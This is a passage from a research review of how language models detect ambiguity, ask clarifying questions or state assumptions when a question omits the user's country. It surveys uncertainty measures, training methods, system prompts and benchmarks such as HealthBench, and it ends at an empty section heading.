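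Dutta and colleagues tried a related method in which the model simulates eight possible intentions behind a question and asks a clarifying question when the entropy of those intentions exceeds 0.5. It didn't help GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, where wrong assumptions rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.86 per conversation. One would expect this if the simulated intentions mostly agreed.

Replies can also disagree when a question is clear, because the model may not know the answer or several answers may be acceptable. To separate these causes, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three questions. One question in each set had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models.

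Their score is 1 if a measure ranks replies perfectly from most to least reliable and 0 if it does no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which follows the four steps above, scored 0.59 on the questions with a single answer. When Goloburda and colleagues added the questions with a missing detail, its score fell to 0.44, and the best of the 16 measures reached 0.45. The measures overstate a model's uncertainty when it gives varied but acceptable answers, and they understate it when the model settles on a single reading of an incomplete question.

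*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which another model reads the conflicting replies and decides whether they stem from an ambiguous question or missing knowledge. Uncertainty fell sharply when the researchers clarified the questions this second model had labelled ambiguous. But the approach works only when the replies disagree, so it can't detect ambiguity either when the first model makes the same assumption every time.

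### Comparing answers before and after a clarification

The blind spot shrinks if the model has to consider other countries explicitly. It first writes several clarified versions of the question, such as "When does the tax year end in the United Kingdom?", and answers each one several times. The software then compares the variation across all the answers with the variation within each version:

ambiguity = entropy of all the answers together − average entropy of the answers to each version

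Suppose the model with the strong US default writes one version of the question for the United States and one for the United Kingdom. It always answers 31 December to the US version and 5 April to the UK version. The pooled answers split evenly, so their entropy is 1, while the entropy within each version is 0. The difference of 1 reveals an ambiguity that sampling the original question missed. If the model didn't know the British date and gave a different one each time, the entropy within that version would be high, which points to missing knowledge.

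The result depends on which versions of the question the model writes. A variant that needs less compute has the model rewrite the question once to make it clearer, then measures how much its uncertainty falls. A model that assumes the United States will probably write "When does the US tax year end?" Its entropy is 0 both before and after the rewrite, so the question again appears clear.

### Ambiguity relative to a model

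In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a question is ambiguous also depends on the model answering it. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question is ambiguous only for a model that has information about both films.

They call the number of correct answers across all the meanings of a question its world ambiguity. Its model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. Countries with the same answer count once, so the United States and Canada don't make the tax-year question more ambiguous. Tang and colleagues estimate model ambiguity with a procedure called CircleClar:

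1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer to the original question, and merge answers with the same meaning.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question to which that answer would be correct.
3. Put each clarified question to the model several times without showing it the original answer.
4. Keep an answer only if the model returns to it often enough.

For the tax question, the model might list 5 April, write "When does the tax year end in the United Kingdom?" and then answer 5 April again. If it had listed 30 September by mistake, it would probably not give that date again. The assistant asks for clarification if two or more answers remain after this check, answers if one remains, and declines to answer if none do.

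CircleClar recovered the correct set of answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and test set. Its advantage was smaller with stronger models. On 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, it scored 49.3 out of 100 with GPT-5.5, compared with 46.9 for asking the model once to list all plausible answers. Most older detection methods performed close to chance when Tang and colleagues used model ambiguity as the standard.

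The rule for choosing a reply works better for questions about films than for questions that depend on the user's country. Suppose a model has learned that Britain has its own tax year but not when it ends. The model can supply only the American date, so under the rule the assistant answers with it, and the person in Leeds gets the wrong date. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out meanings a model can recognise but not answer. An assistant with web search could look up the British date, so its next step shouldn't depend only on what the model has memorised.

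The rule also ignores how likely each meaning is. A model that can give the tax dates of a hundred countries would always ask, even if the user wrote in Japanese and was probably in Japan. A detector can show that the answer depends on the country, but deciding whether to ask also requires the probabilities and stakes from the earlier decision rule.

### Raters who see only one reply

A common explanation for why models seldom ask is that the preference ratings used to train them favor immediate answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters normally judge only the next reply. An American rater who compares "31 December" with "Which country do you pay tax in?" sees a complete, correct answer and a question they would have to answer first. The rater never sees the better answer that the question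 could have led to. Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as speculation and use it to motivate a different training method.

The most direct evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which counted the replies containing a question in UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, so a model that learns from this data gets a small push away from asking. But the dataset is synthetic, so it's weak evidence about human raters, and the count included every kind of question, even an offer of further help.

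They also trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these preferences and compared it with people giving emotional support online. As training went on, the model agreed less with these people about when to ask for clarification. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of its replies before this training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error.

Models trained on real human feedback showed a similar decline. Clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements fell by an average of 7% with one training method and 12% with another. These results support the idea that preference training discourages asking. They don't establish that it is the main reason models seldom ask, because models rarely asked for clarification even before preference training.

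### Tests that reward an answer

Tests may also discourage models from asking. One of Su and Cardie's scores counts an answer to an ambiguous question as correct if it fits any of the question's meanings. "31 December" would get full marks on the tax question regardless of who was asking, and a clarifying question would get none. LUCid gives no credit for a clarifying question either.

In AM-Bench, nobody replies when an agent stops to ask a question, so the task usually stays unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by substituting the agent's results on the complete version of the same task. This raised the success rate on tasks with no stated goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, so the ordinary score left out most of the benefit those questions could have had.

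A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will favour the version that guesses. This incentive is plausible, but none of these studies measured how much it affects the models that companies release.

A simpler possible explanation is that models seldom ask because they don't consider different interpretations when they just have to answer. Su and Cardie argue that training teaches models to hide their awareness of ambiguity, but their evidence of awareness comes from a prompt that defines ambiguity and tells the model to list different interpretations. The model may produce those interpretations only because of that prompt. If so, a developer would need to get the model to check for ambiguity before it answers.

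### How often people ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied conversation logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. The finding that models clarify a third as often as people is based on these figures, but they compare assistants with their users, who have different roles. In MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

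The human assistants asked far more follow-up questions than the models. When Shaikh and colleagues labelled conversations by hand, much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. "Which country do you pay tax in?" could be either. The 2% figure may therefore understate how often human assistants collect the details they need. Users corrected the human assistants or rephrased a request in about 7% of turns, compared with 23% in the chatbot logs. The conversations covered different tasks, so part of that gap may be unrelated to how often the assistants asked questions.

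The same researchers built a test, RIFTS, from requests that seemed likely to need a question from the assistant. Models from 2024 and early 2025 asked an appropriate one only 2.2% of the time. Some of the requests, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", have a useful general answer, so answering without asking isn't always a mistake.

The 2023 study offers a fairer comparison because it gave GPT-3.5 the same conversations as the people and had it write the next turn. People seldom asked for clarification, and GPT-3.5 asked even less often. Language teachers asked in 3.8% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. Emotional supporters asked in 3.1% of theirs, and GPT-3.5 never asked in those conversations.

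People also leave many ambiguities unresolved on purpose. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the video game Minecraft. The instructions contained phrases like "the previous one" that could refer to more than one thing. Only one builder's question came close to addressing such a phrase. The builders usually placed a block and then asked "like that?"

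Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, while the builders had asked about none. Unlike the builders, no model acted first and then checked. The numbers are small, and the prompt had told the models to ask about anything unclear, so these results don't show how often they would ask unprompted.

Acting first made sense in Minecraft because the person giving instructions could see each block and correct a mistake in seconds. An assistant can come closest to this by stating its assumption and inviting the user to correct it, such as "In the United States, it's 31 December. Do you pay tax there?" If the assistant guesses without saying so, the user may not realize there is a mistake to correct.

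The builders did ask when an instruction left out something they couldn't work out. One who was told to add two blocks to make a T shape asked "what color blocks?" A missing country is more like the missing colour than an unclear "that", because the tax question contains no clue to which country the person in Leeds means.

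## How can a model be trained to ask or to state its assumption?

If raters who see one reply at a time favour a finished answer over a question, developers can change what training rewards. The methods researchers have tried make models ask more questions or list more alternatives, but several also make them do so when the request is already clear.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

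Zhang, Knox and Choi based a training method on their explanation of why raters discourage questions. For each request, a small open model wrote six clarifying questions, and another version of it wrote a direct answer. The researchers then simulated several users, one for each correct answer in AmbigQA or a related set of Google searches. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave a final answer.

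The researchers scored a clarifying question by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and a direct answer by the share for whom it was already right. If the scores tied, they preferred the direct answer. They then trained the model on pairs of replies, making it more likely to write the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

Suppose the request is "When does the tax year end?" and the model has learned the dates for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa. The dates differ, so there are four simulated users, one for each country.

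| Reply | An American rater who sees only this reply | Simulated users satisfied after one more exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "31 December" | Correct and complete | 1 of 4 |
| "Which country do you pay tax in?" | No answer yet | 4 of 4 |
| "Do you mean individuals or companies?" | No answer yet | 1 of 4 |

The American rater would pick "31 December", but under the new scoring the question about the country ranks first. Asking whether the user means individuals or companies doesn't help, because all four users say "individuals" and the model still answers "31 December". That question therefore ties with the direct answer, and ties go to the direct answer. As a result, the model also learns which question to ask.

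The result changes in German because Germany, Austria and Switzerland share a date, so there is only one correct answer and one simulated user. Every reply in the table would satisfy that user, and the tie rule favours the direct answer. This rule works badly if the model has learned only the American date. Asking then satisfies one user in four, the same as guessing, so the training favours a silent guess that misleads the person in Leeds.

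Counting each answer once also ignores how many people need it. Tax returns are normally due on 15 March in Japan and 15 April in the United States. If the question is in Japanese, asking which country the user means would satisfy both simulated users and giving the Japanese date would satisfy only one, even though about 97% of people who write in Japanese are probably in Japan. Weighting the users by their numbers wouldn't be enough, because asking would still score 1.00 and the direct answer 0.97. If the developer also deducted 0.1 for asking and counted a wrong answer as 0, asking would score 0.90 and the direct answer would still score 0.97.

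The researchers tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the answers by F1, which falls when a model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it answered directly. When it always asked a clarifying question first, it scored 30.9 after training on ordinary single-reply preferences and 36.5 after training with the new method. A version that could choose whether to ask did so for 57% of requests and scored 29.1.

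That version was poor at deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. Its decisions were a little more useful than that comparison suggests, because the training rewards asking only when the model can use the reply.

Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users had seen the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply could still narrow the possibilities in a way that a person who doesn't know the answer could not. Always asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on unambiguous requests, which needed no clarification.

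The method trained models only to ask or to give one answer. The same scoring could also teach them to state an assumption, though Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't test this. A reply such as "In the United States, 31 December. Do you pay tax somewhere else?" would satisfy the American at once and the other three after they wrote back. It would tie with the plain question at 4 of 4, and beat it if each extra message lowered the score.

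### Rewarding the whole conversation

Some requests need more than one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, continued the conversation after each reply. The score for a conversation was:

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

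Task success measures how closely the final document, code or solution matches a reference. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average score of several simulated continuations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, then had 201 people write documents with the trained model, the original, or the original with a prompt encouraging questions. People using the trained model finished 10.4% faster than those using the original and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted original. This is stronger evidence than usual, because most studies of clarification training use only simulated users.

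The trained model had more trouble knowing when not to ask. On a set of questions about short passages, a version trained only on coding conversations asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The engagement term may be partly responsible, since a reply with a question in it can look more engaging even when the user only needs a simple fact.

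Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used separate rewards for deciding to ask and for asking something useful. Their method, CIGAsk, measures usefulness with a frozen copy of the model:

reward for a question = 0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with the user's reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)]

Suppose the copy gives "5 April" a probability of 0.2 before the user replies and 0.9 after they write "the UK". The reward is 0.3 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2), or 0.45. If the assistant had asked about individuals and companies, the probability would have stayed at about 0.2 and the reward would have been 0.

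The reward for deciding whether to ask relies on human labels of which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. If it answers a clear request directly, it gets no bonus beyond the reward for a correct answer.

Li and colleagues tested this on questions about financial tables, many of which left out the year. The trained Qwen2.5 7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. When they removed the reward for deciding whether to ask, those rates fell to 17.1% and 3.6%, so the model learned to ask mostly from the labels.

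Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, and the model asks for clarification on 26% of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. It asked less often on general trivia, on about 5.6% of questions in one set and 9.4% in another.

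In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) selected 4,930 detailed requests from real requests to a commercial assistant. They wrote two vaguer versions of each, one that hid the goal and one that also removed details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points became "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers had removed the information themselves, they knew what a good question should recover.

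The DialogGRPO method runs its user simulator before training rather than during it. A strong model that can see the missing information proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and the simulated user answers them. Each question's score combines the missing information it recovered with how well the conversation could go afterwards. The trained model learns to favour questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point.

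The trained Qwen3.5 27B asked about 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. But on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which the training didn't include, it asked only 16% of the time, up from 1%. A model that has learned to ask about visibly incomplete requests, such as "Help me work on this article", may still not ask about ambiguous questions that look complete, such as "When does the tax year end?"

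### Giving several answers in one reply

A model can also learn to answer the possible meanings of a request in one reply. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained Qwen3 4B to write up to five interpretations of a request, each followed by its answer. For the tax question, such a model would give the dates for several countries and label each date with its country. Training requires only a list of correct answers for each request, which is easier to collect than good clarifying questions.

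The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

ambiguous request: reward = correct answers found ÷ all correct answers

clear request: reward = correct answers found ÷ answers given

If an ambiguous request has four correct dates and the reply gives the American, British and Australian ones, the reward is 3 ÷ 4. For "When does HMRC's tax year end?", a reply of 5 April gets a reward of 1, and a reply that adds 31 December gets 1 ÷ 2. A wrong extra date does not lower the reward when the request is ambiguous, so the training does not directly discourage the model from guessing a country's date.

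The method worked best when a computer could check the answers. In a test of turning ambiguous requests into database queries, the trained model found every valid interpretation 74.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the same model with only a prompt and 18.3% for a much larger Qwen model. On questions about passages, the trained model scored 61.0% and the other two each scored 45.5%.

The trained model still offered too many alternatives on the passages. When a question was clear, the reply included the right answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right, almost the same as before training. One possible cause is that ambiguous questions made up three-quarters of the training data. They were only about one in nine of the original training questions, but Saparina and Lapata repeated them because they are harder to learn.

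Other errors matter more for questions about countries. The model sometimes ignored earlier turns, and sometimes paired a sound interpretation with a wrong answer. Giving an American date under the heading "United Kingdom" would be worse than guessing the country without saying so, because the heading would make users more likely to trust the date. The limit of five interpretations also suits questions about films better than questions about tax law. Saparina and Lapata suggest asking a clarifying question when there are more than five.

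### Learning from disagreement between models

The methods above all need someone to supply correct answers, labels or detailed requests. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids human labels by sending each request to five different models and grouping answers that mean the same thing. It treats the request as needing clarification if the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.50 when four answers agree and one differs, so one different answer is enough.

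A separate model judges whether the request itself lacks essential information. When the two verdicts conflict, as they did for 52% of the training examples, another model decides between them. If the final verdict is to ask, a model writes three questions with simulated replies, and the system keeps the question that most reduces the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples made this way. The model correctly decided whether to ask in 81.9%, 87.0% and 65.2% of the requests in three tests. An earlier method scored about the same with roughly 120,000 examples. In the second test, 88.0% of the requests needed clarification, so a model that always asked would have scored higher. The third test was split evenly between requests that needed clarification and requests that didn't, so its result is a better guide to how well the model chooses.

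Using five models doesn't help detect a missing country if they all default to the same one. All five came from Chinese developers, and the Chinese models in Wang and Suresh's single-answer test used American rules in 81% of their English replies. If five models each did so independently, all five would give the American answer about 35% of the time, and the entropy of their answers would then be 0. They would probably agree more often than that, since they are trained on similar text. The model that judges the request itself might still detect that the country is missing.

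The same problem affects how the system picks a question. Suppose all five models answer 31 December, and then all five answer 5 April once the simulated user has written "the UK". The entropy is 0 both times, so the question appears useless even though it corrected the answer. A developer could fix this by also checking whether the answer changes, but Yang and colleagues don't report trying this.

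### How the training goes wrong

Models learn to ask too often when the reward counts the benefits of questions but not their drawbacks. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) compared several rewards on maths problems. Rewarding helpfulness alone improved accuracy but led to the longest conversations and a tendency to ask too much, so the researchers had to reward efficiency too. A training set with too few clear requests could have a similar effect, because it would contain few examples where asking is a mistake.

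A model can also fail by asking for something the user has already said. One person in the CollabLLM study complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". CLAIM can't teach a model to avoid this, because its training requests have no earlier conversation to check. DialogGRPO's scoring helps, because a question that recovers nothing new scores below the average of its alternatives.

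Simulated users make asking look easier than it is. In work by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, the simulated user holds the complete request, answers every relevant question accurately and stays patient for up to ten turns. The researchers expect real people to give partial answers, change the subject or refuse, and they describe their results as a likely upper bound. A simulated user also always knows which country's answer they need, unlike the consultant in Madrid.

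More realistic simulators could reduce this problem. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained a simulator to write replies that a language model acting as judge couldn't tell from a real user's. Both people and models found the results more human, but the simulator could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant improved after training against either a specially trained simulator or an ordinary prompted one. Neither result shows that the assistant would stop bothering impatient people with questions.

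Even with a perfect simulator, using the same penalty for every question can teach a model to ask at the wrong times. In the earlier examples, the penalty for asking was 0.1 for a tax deadline and 2 for someone whose father had collapsed. A model trained with 0.1 throughout could learn to ask the second person for their country before giving any emergency number. With 2 throughout, it would hardly ever ask about tax. Giving every correct answer the same reward causes a similar problem, because recommending the wrong printer paper then lowers the reward as much as causing a missed deadline.

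Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions may place the greatest burden on newcomers, international students and multilingual users who don't yet know the official terms. These users' language is also the poorest guide to their country, so an assistant that asks only when unsure will ask them most.

One response is to give the model the penalty for asking a question as an input. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the penalties during training and told the model what they were, so that a developer can set them later without retraining. A developer could raise the penalty for a question in a voice assistant for drivers and lower it in a tool that drafts contracts. Somebody still has to choose the values, and a single setting for a whole product would again treat tax questions and emergencies alike.

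### Training data for a missing country

No published study seems to have trained a model specifically to ask, or to state its assumption, when a question leaves out the country. AmbigQA includes questions whose answers differ by country, and Yang and colleagues give a request for coffee shops as an example of missing information, but neither study reports separate results for a missing country.

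The closest work concerns how a model uses the country once it is given. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on news articles, placing each article's web address, country and continent before its text. They compared these with models trained on the same articles without the labels. The test had 1,700 questions that didn't name a country, such as which agency publishes census figures. The researchers asked each question for two countries with different answers and checked whether the model's preferred answer changed to match the country.

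At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on labelled articles switched correctly for 24.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.4% for the other model. Both received the country during the test. The improvement is small, and the better model still failed on about three-quarters of the pairs, though much larger models may do better. The web address alone provided most of the benefit, probably because it often contains a country code such as ".uk". Developers who strip addresses from their training text may therefore be removing a readily available clue to where each fact applies.

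This kind of training would help an assistant use the reply "the UK" but wouldn't teach it to ask which country the user is in. The table gives examples that might teach it to ask. The design is an inference from the studies above, and nobody appears to have tested it.

| Kind of example | User's message | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Country absent | "When does the tax year end?" | A question about the country, or dates labelled with their countries |
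| Country implied | "I've had a letter from HMRC. When does the tax year end?" | 5 April, labelled as the UK date |
| Country stated | "I pay tax in Australia. When does the tax year end?" | 30 June, with no question |
| Language and country apart | The same question in Korean, from someone who has said they work in Melbourne | 30 June, in Korean, labelled as the Australian date |
| Same answer in the likely countries | The same question in German | 31 December, labelled with Germany, Austria and Switzerland |
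| Same answer everywhere | "How many days are there in a leap year?" | 366, with no country |

The first three rows should use the same question, just as Zhang, Bao and colleagues use vague and complete versions of the same request. If every tax question in the data lacked a country and every cooking question had one, the model could learn to ask whenever the topic is tax, without looking for the country. Some examples should place the clue several turns earlier, so that the model learns to check the conversation before it asks.

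LocQA is a starting point for training data that combines languages with countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues chose questions whose answers are specific, easy to translate and fairly stable over time. But LocQA's pairs of language and country leave out smaller communities of speakers, so a model trained only on them could learn to assume that anyone writing in Korean is in Korea. The data would also need examples such as a student from Seoul who lives in Melbourne and writes in Korean, or a woman in Chicago who asks in Spanish about a house in Puebla.

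LocQA's lack of variety is a bigger obstacle to training on it than its size. Writing each of its 2,156 answers once with the country implied and once with it stated would give 4,312 examples. The version with no country is the same for everyone who shares a language, so it adds only 44 questions in 12 languages, or 528 examples. The total of 4,840 is close to the number of requests that DialogGRPO's training used. But a model could memorise that these 44 questions depend on the country, so thousands of different questions with a few countries each would be better. Keeping LocQA out of the training would also preserve it as a test.

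The last two rows of the table are meant to prevent over-asking, and the training data probably needs more examples of these two types than of all the others combined, because most of what people ask an assistant doesn't depend on their country. As the figures for CIGAsk illustrate, even a modest rate of mistakes on clear requests can outweigh the useful questions.

Wang and Suresh's advice could help settle the first row. When rules differ between countries, they recommend asking for the user's location or opening with the country the answer assumes. If the assistant has to answer before it can ask, they suggest a brief outline covering several countries. The examples should also vary in stakes, so that the model learns to give emergency numbers at once and to ask before it drafts a contract.

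### Is a system prompt enough?

A developer can add an instruction to the system prompt in a minute. Training CIGAsk's larger model took about 22 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and making 1,000 examples for CLAIM used about 5.7 million tokens. A company that builds on someone else's model may not be able to retrain it.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same model, Qwen3.5 27B. The table shows how often it asked a question.

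| | Goal hidden | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| System prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Training to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions far more often but barely improved its judgment of when to ask. The prompted model asked about complete requests more often than about requests with a hidden goal. Training the model to imitate good conversations produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the examples mattered more than the elaborate scoring.

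Prompting models to ask also worked poorly in other studies. When a prompt let Qwen2.5 7B choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous financial questions and 41% of the clear ones. In the CollabLLM study, one person said that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Dutta and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity also made it repeat questions, though leading models may still follow such instructions better than the small and medium-sized models in the other studies.

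All of those prompts encouraged questions in general. An instruction about countries could be much narrower: "If the answer depends on the country, say which country it is for." The model would still have to recognise that the answer varies by country, but it wouldn't have to decide whether asking is worth the user's time. If it applied the rule too widely, the reader would see a few unnecessary words instead of an unnecessary question. None of these studies tested such an instruction. It would be easy to try before any training, and once someone had checked the replies, they could be used as training examples.

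## How should this behaviour be tested?

A developer who tells a model to name the country in its reply whenever the answer depends on it needs to check whether the replies improve. Accuracy on questions that already name a country won't show this, because a model could get them all right and still answer "31 December", without saying which country that date applies to, whenever a user leaves the country out.

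Counting clarifying questions is no better, because needless questions also raise the count. The system prompt that Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested would look like a large improvement by this measure, although it barely improved the model's judgement of when to ask.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests that examiners testing medical models list, before scoring, which requests for information are essential and which are merely useful. A model scores badly if it misses an essential request or makes it too late to affect the decision, and loses marks for poorly targeted questions. A good question earns credit even if the patient can't answer it. The scheme is still a proposal, but it would be easy to adapt to cases like the tax question, where asking for the user's country is essential and asking about their marital status isn't.

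### Telling the judge what the assistant doesn't know

A test can also withhold the user's country from the assistant but tell whoever judges the reply. A judge who knows that the user is in Leeds will see that "31 December" is wrong.

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues measured how much such information changes judges' verdicts. They drew on existing tests of language models for 1,881 requests that lacked important details. Other models wrote the missing context as questions and answers, about nine pairs per request. For a question about how long a child in therapy will take to speak, the context included the child's age and diagnosis. Judges then compared replies from two models. The table shows how often they preferred each model's replies; the remaining comparisons were ties.

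| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Judges and both models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Giving the model judges the context was enough to change which model they preferred. Human judges changed their preference only when the two models being compared also had the context, which changed the replies too. The human results come from fewer than 100 requests per row, so the 40% to 49% split could easily be chance. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges react more strongly because they check the context item by item.

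The "judges only" condition is the useful one when the user's country is unknown, because it shows which users a default reply suits poorly. Malaviya and colleagues used it to rate GPT-4o's default replies for different kinds of user, and the replies seemed to suit Western users best. But the ratings came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.53 for cultural background).

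Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe for Whom?*, applied the same idea to safety. They put health and finance questions with no personal details to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people who might ask, with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in each profile. These are the averages for the three models:

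| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Kempermann and colleagues found that a judge rated the same advice "safe" without the user's profile but "somewhat unsafe" when the profile showed that the user was highly vulnerable. They then added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the models could adapt their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below those from a judge without the profile.

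No human expert checked o3's ratings, and a judge that reads about someone's debts and illness may mark down any advice, good or bad. That problem is smaller for a tax date, which is either right for the user's country or not. But a judge that knows the user is in Leeds can also be unfair to an assistant that had no way to know this. The score should therefore depend on how the assistant handled the missing information, as well as on whether it guessed correctly.

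### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests several of these skills. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, describes 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 scoring criteria, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Of these conversations, 594 test context seeking, which means recognising that information is missing and asking for it. Another 1,097 concern global health, including whether advice suits local resources.

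Each conversation has its own criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model decides which ones the reply meets:

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ total positive points available

Suppose someone asks which number to call because a child has swallowed a cleaning product. Hypothetical criteria might give 6 points for a number labelled with its country, 4 for asking where the user is, and −8 for a number with no country label. If the total is divided by the maximum of 10 points, a labelled American number followed by a question about the user's location would score 1, the labelled number alone 0.6, and an unlabelled number −0.8. Unlike LocQA's global bias score, criteria like these can distinguish an answer that states which country it assumes from one that doesn't.

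Tests can also penalise needless questions. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which a doctor's patient is rapidly losing oxygen. One criterion gives 5 points to a relevant reply that "does not seek unnecessary context".

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.5 for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 on the 1,000 hardest conversations. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching the point where noise hides further progress. It reports no scores by theme, so these results don't show whether newer models ask better questions.

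HealthBench corrects its scores for length, because longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria. Every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by about 3 points. A test of locale-ambiguous questions would need a similar correction. Otherwise, a reply that listed answers for forty countries would nearly always score highest.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports scores by theme for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 35.2% for context seeking and only 19.5% for global health. Every search used settings for an English speaker in the United States, which probably lowered the global-health score. The researchers also left out questions too vague to answer, which are among those where asking for context matters most.

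Some HealthBench criteria assume a particular country. In *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), Indian researchers tested a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health, and it lost points for answers based on Indian laws and prices because the criteria assumed the United States. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) warns that a criterion might require an American or Russian hotline number for a suicidal user, which would be useless in Japan. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan, replacing emergency contacts, insurance rules, drug names and units.

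The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system prompt that tells models to ask focused questions when missing information could materially change the answer, and to give guidance "with explicit assumptions where possible". All four models tried with it scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, even after the correction for length. The prompt also told them to look for mistaken premises, so the gain may not come from better handling of missing information.

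### A test with matched questions

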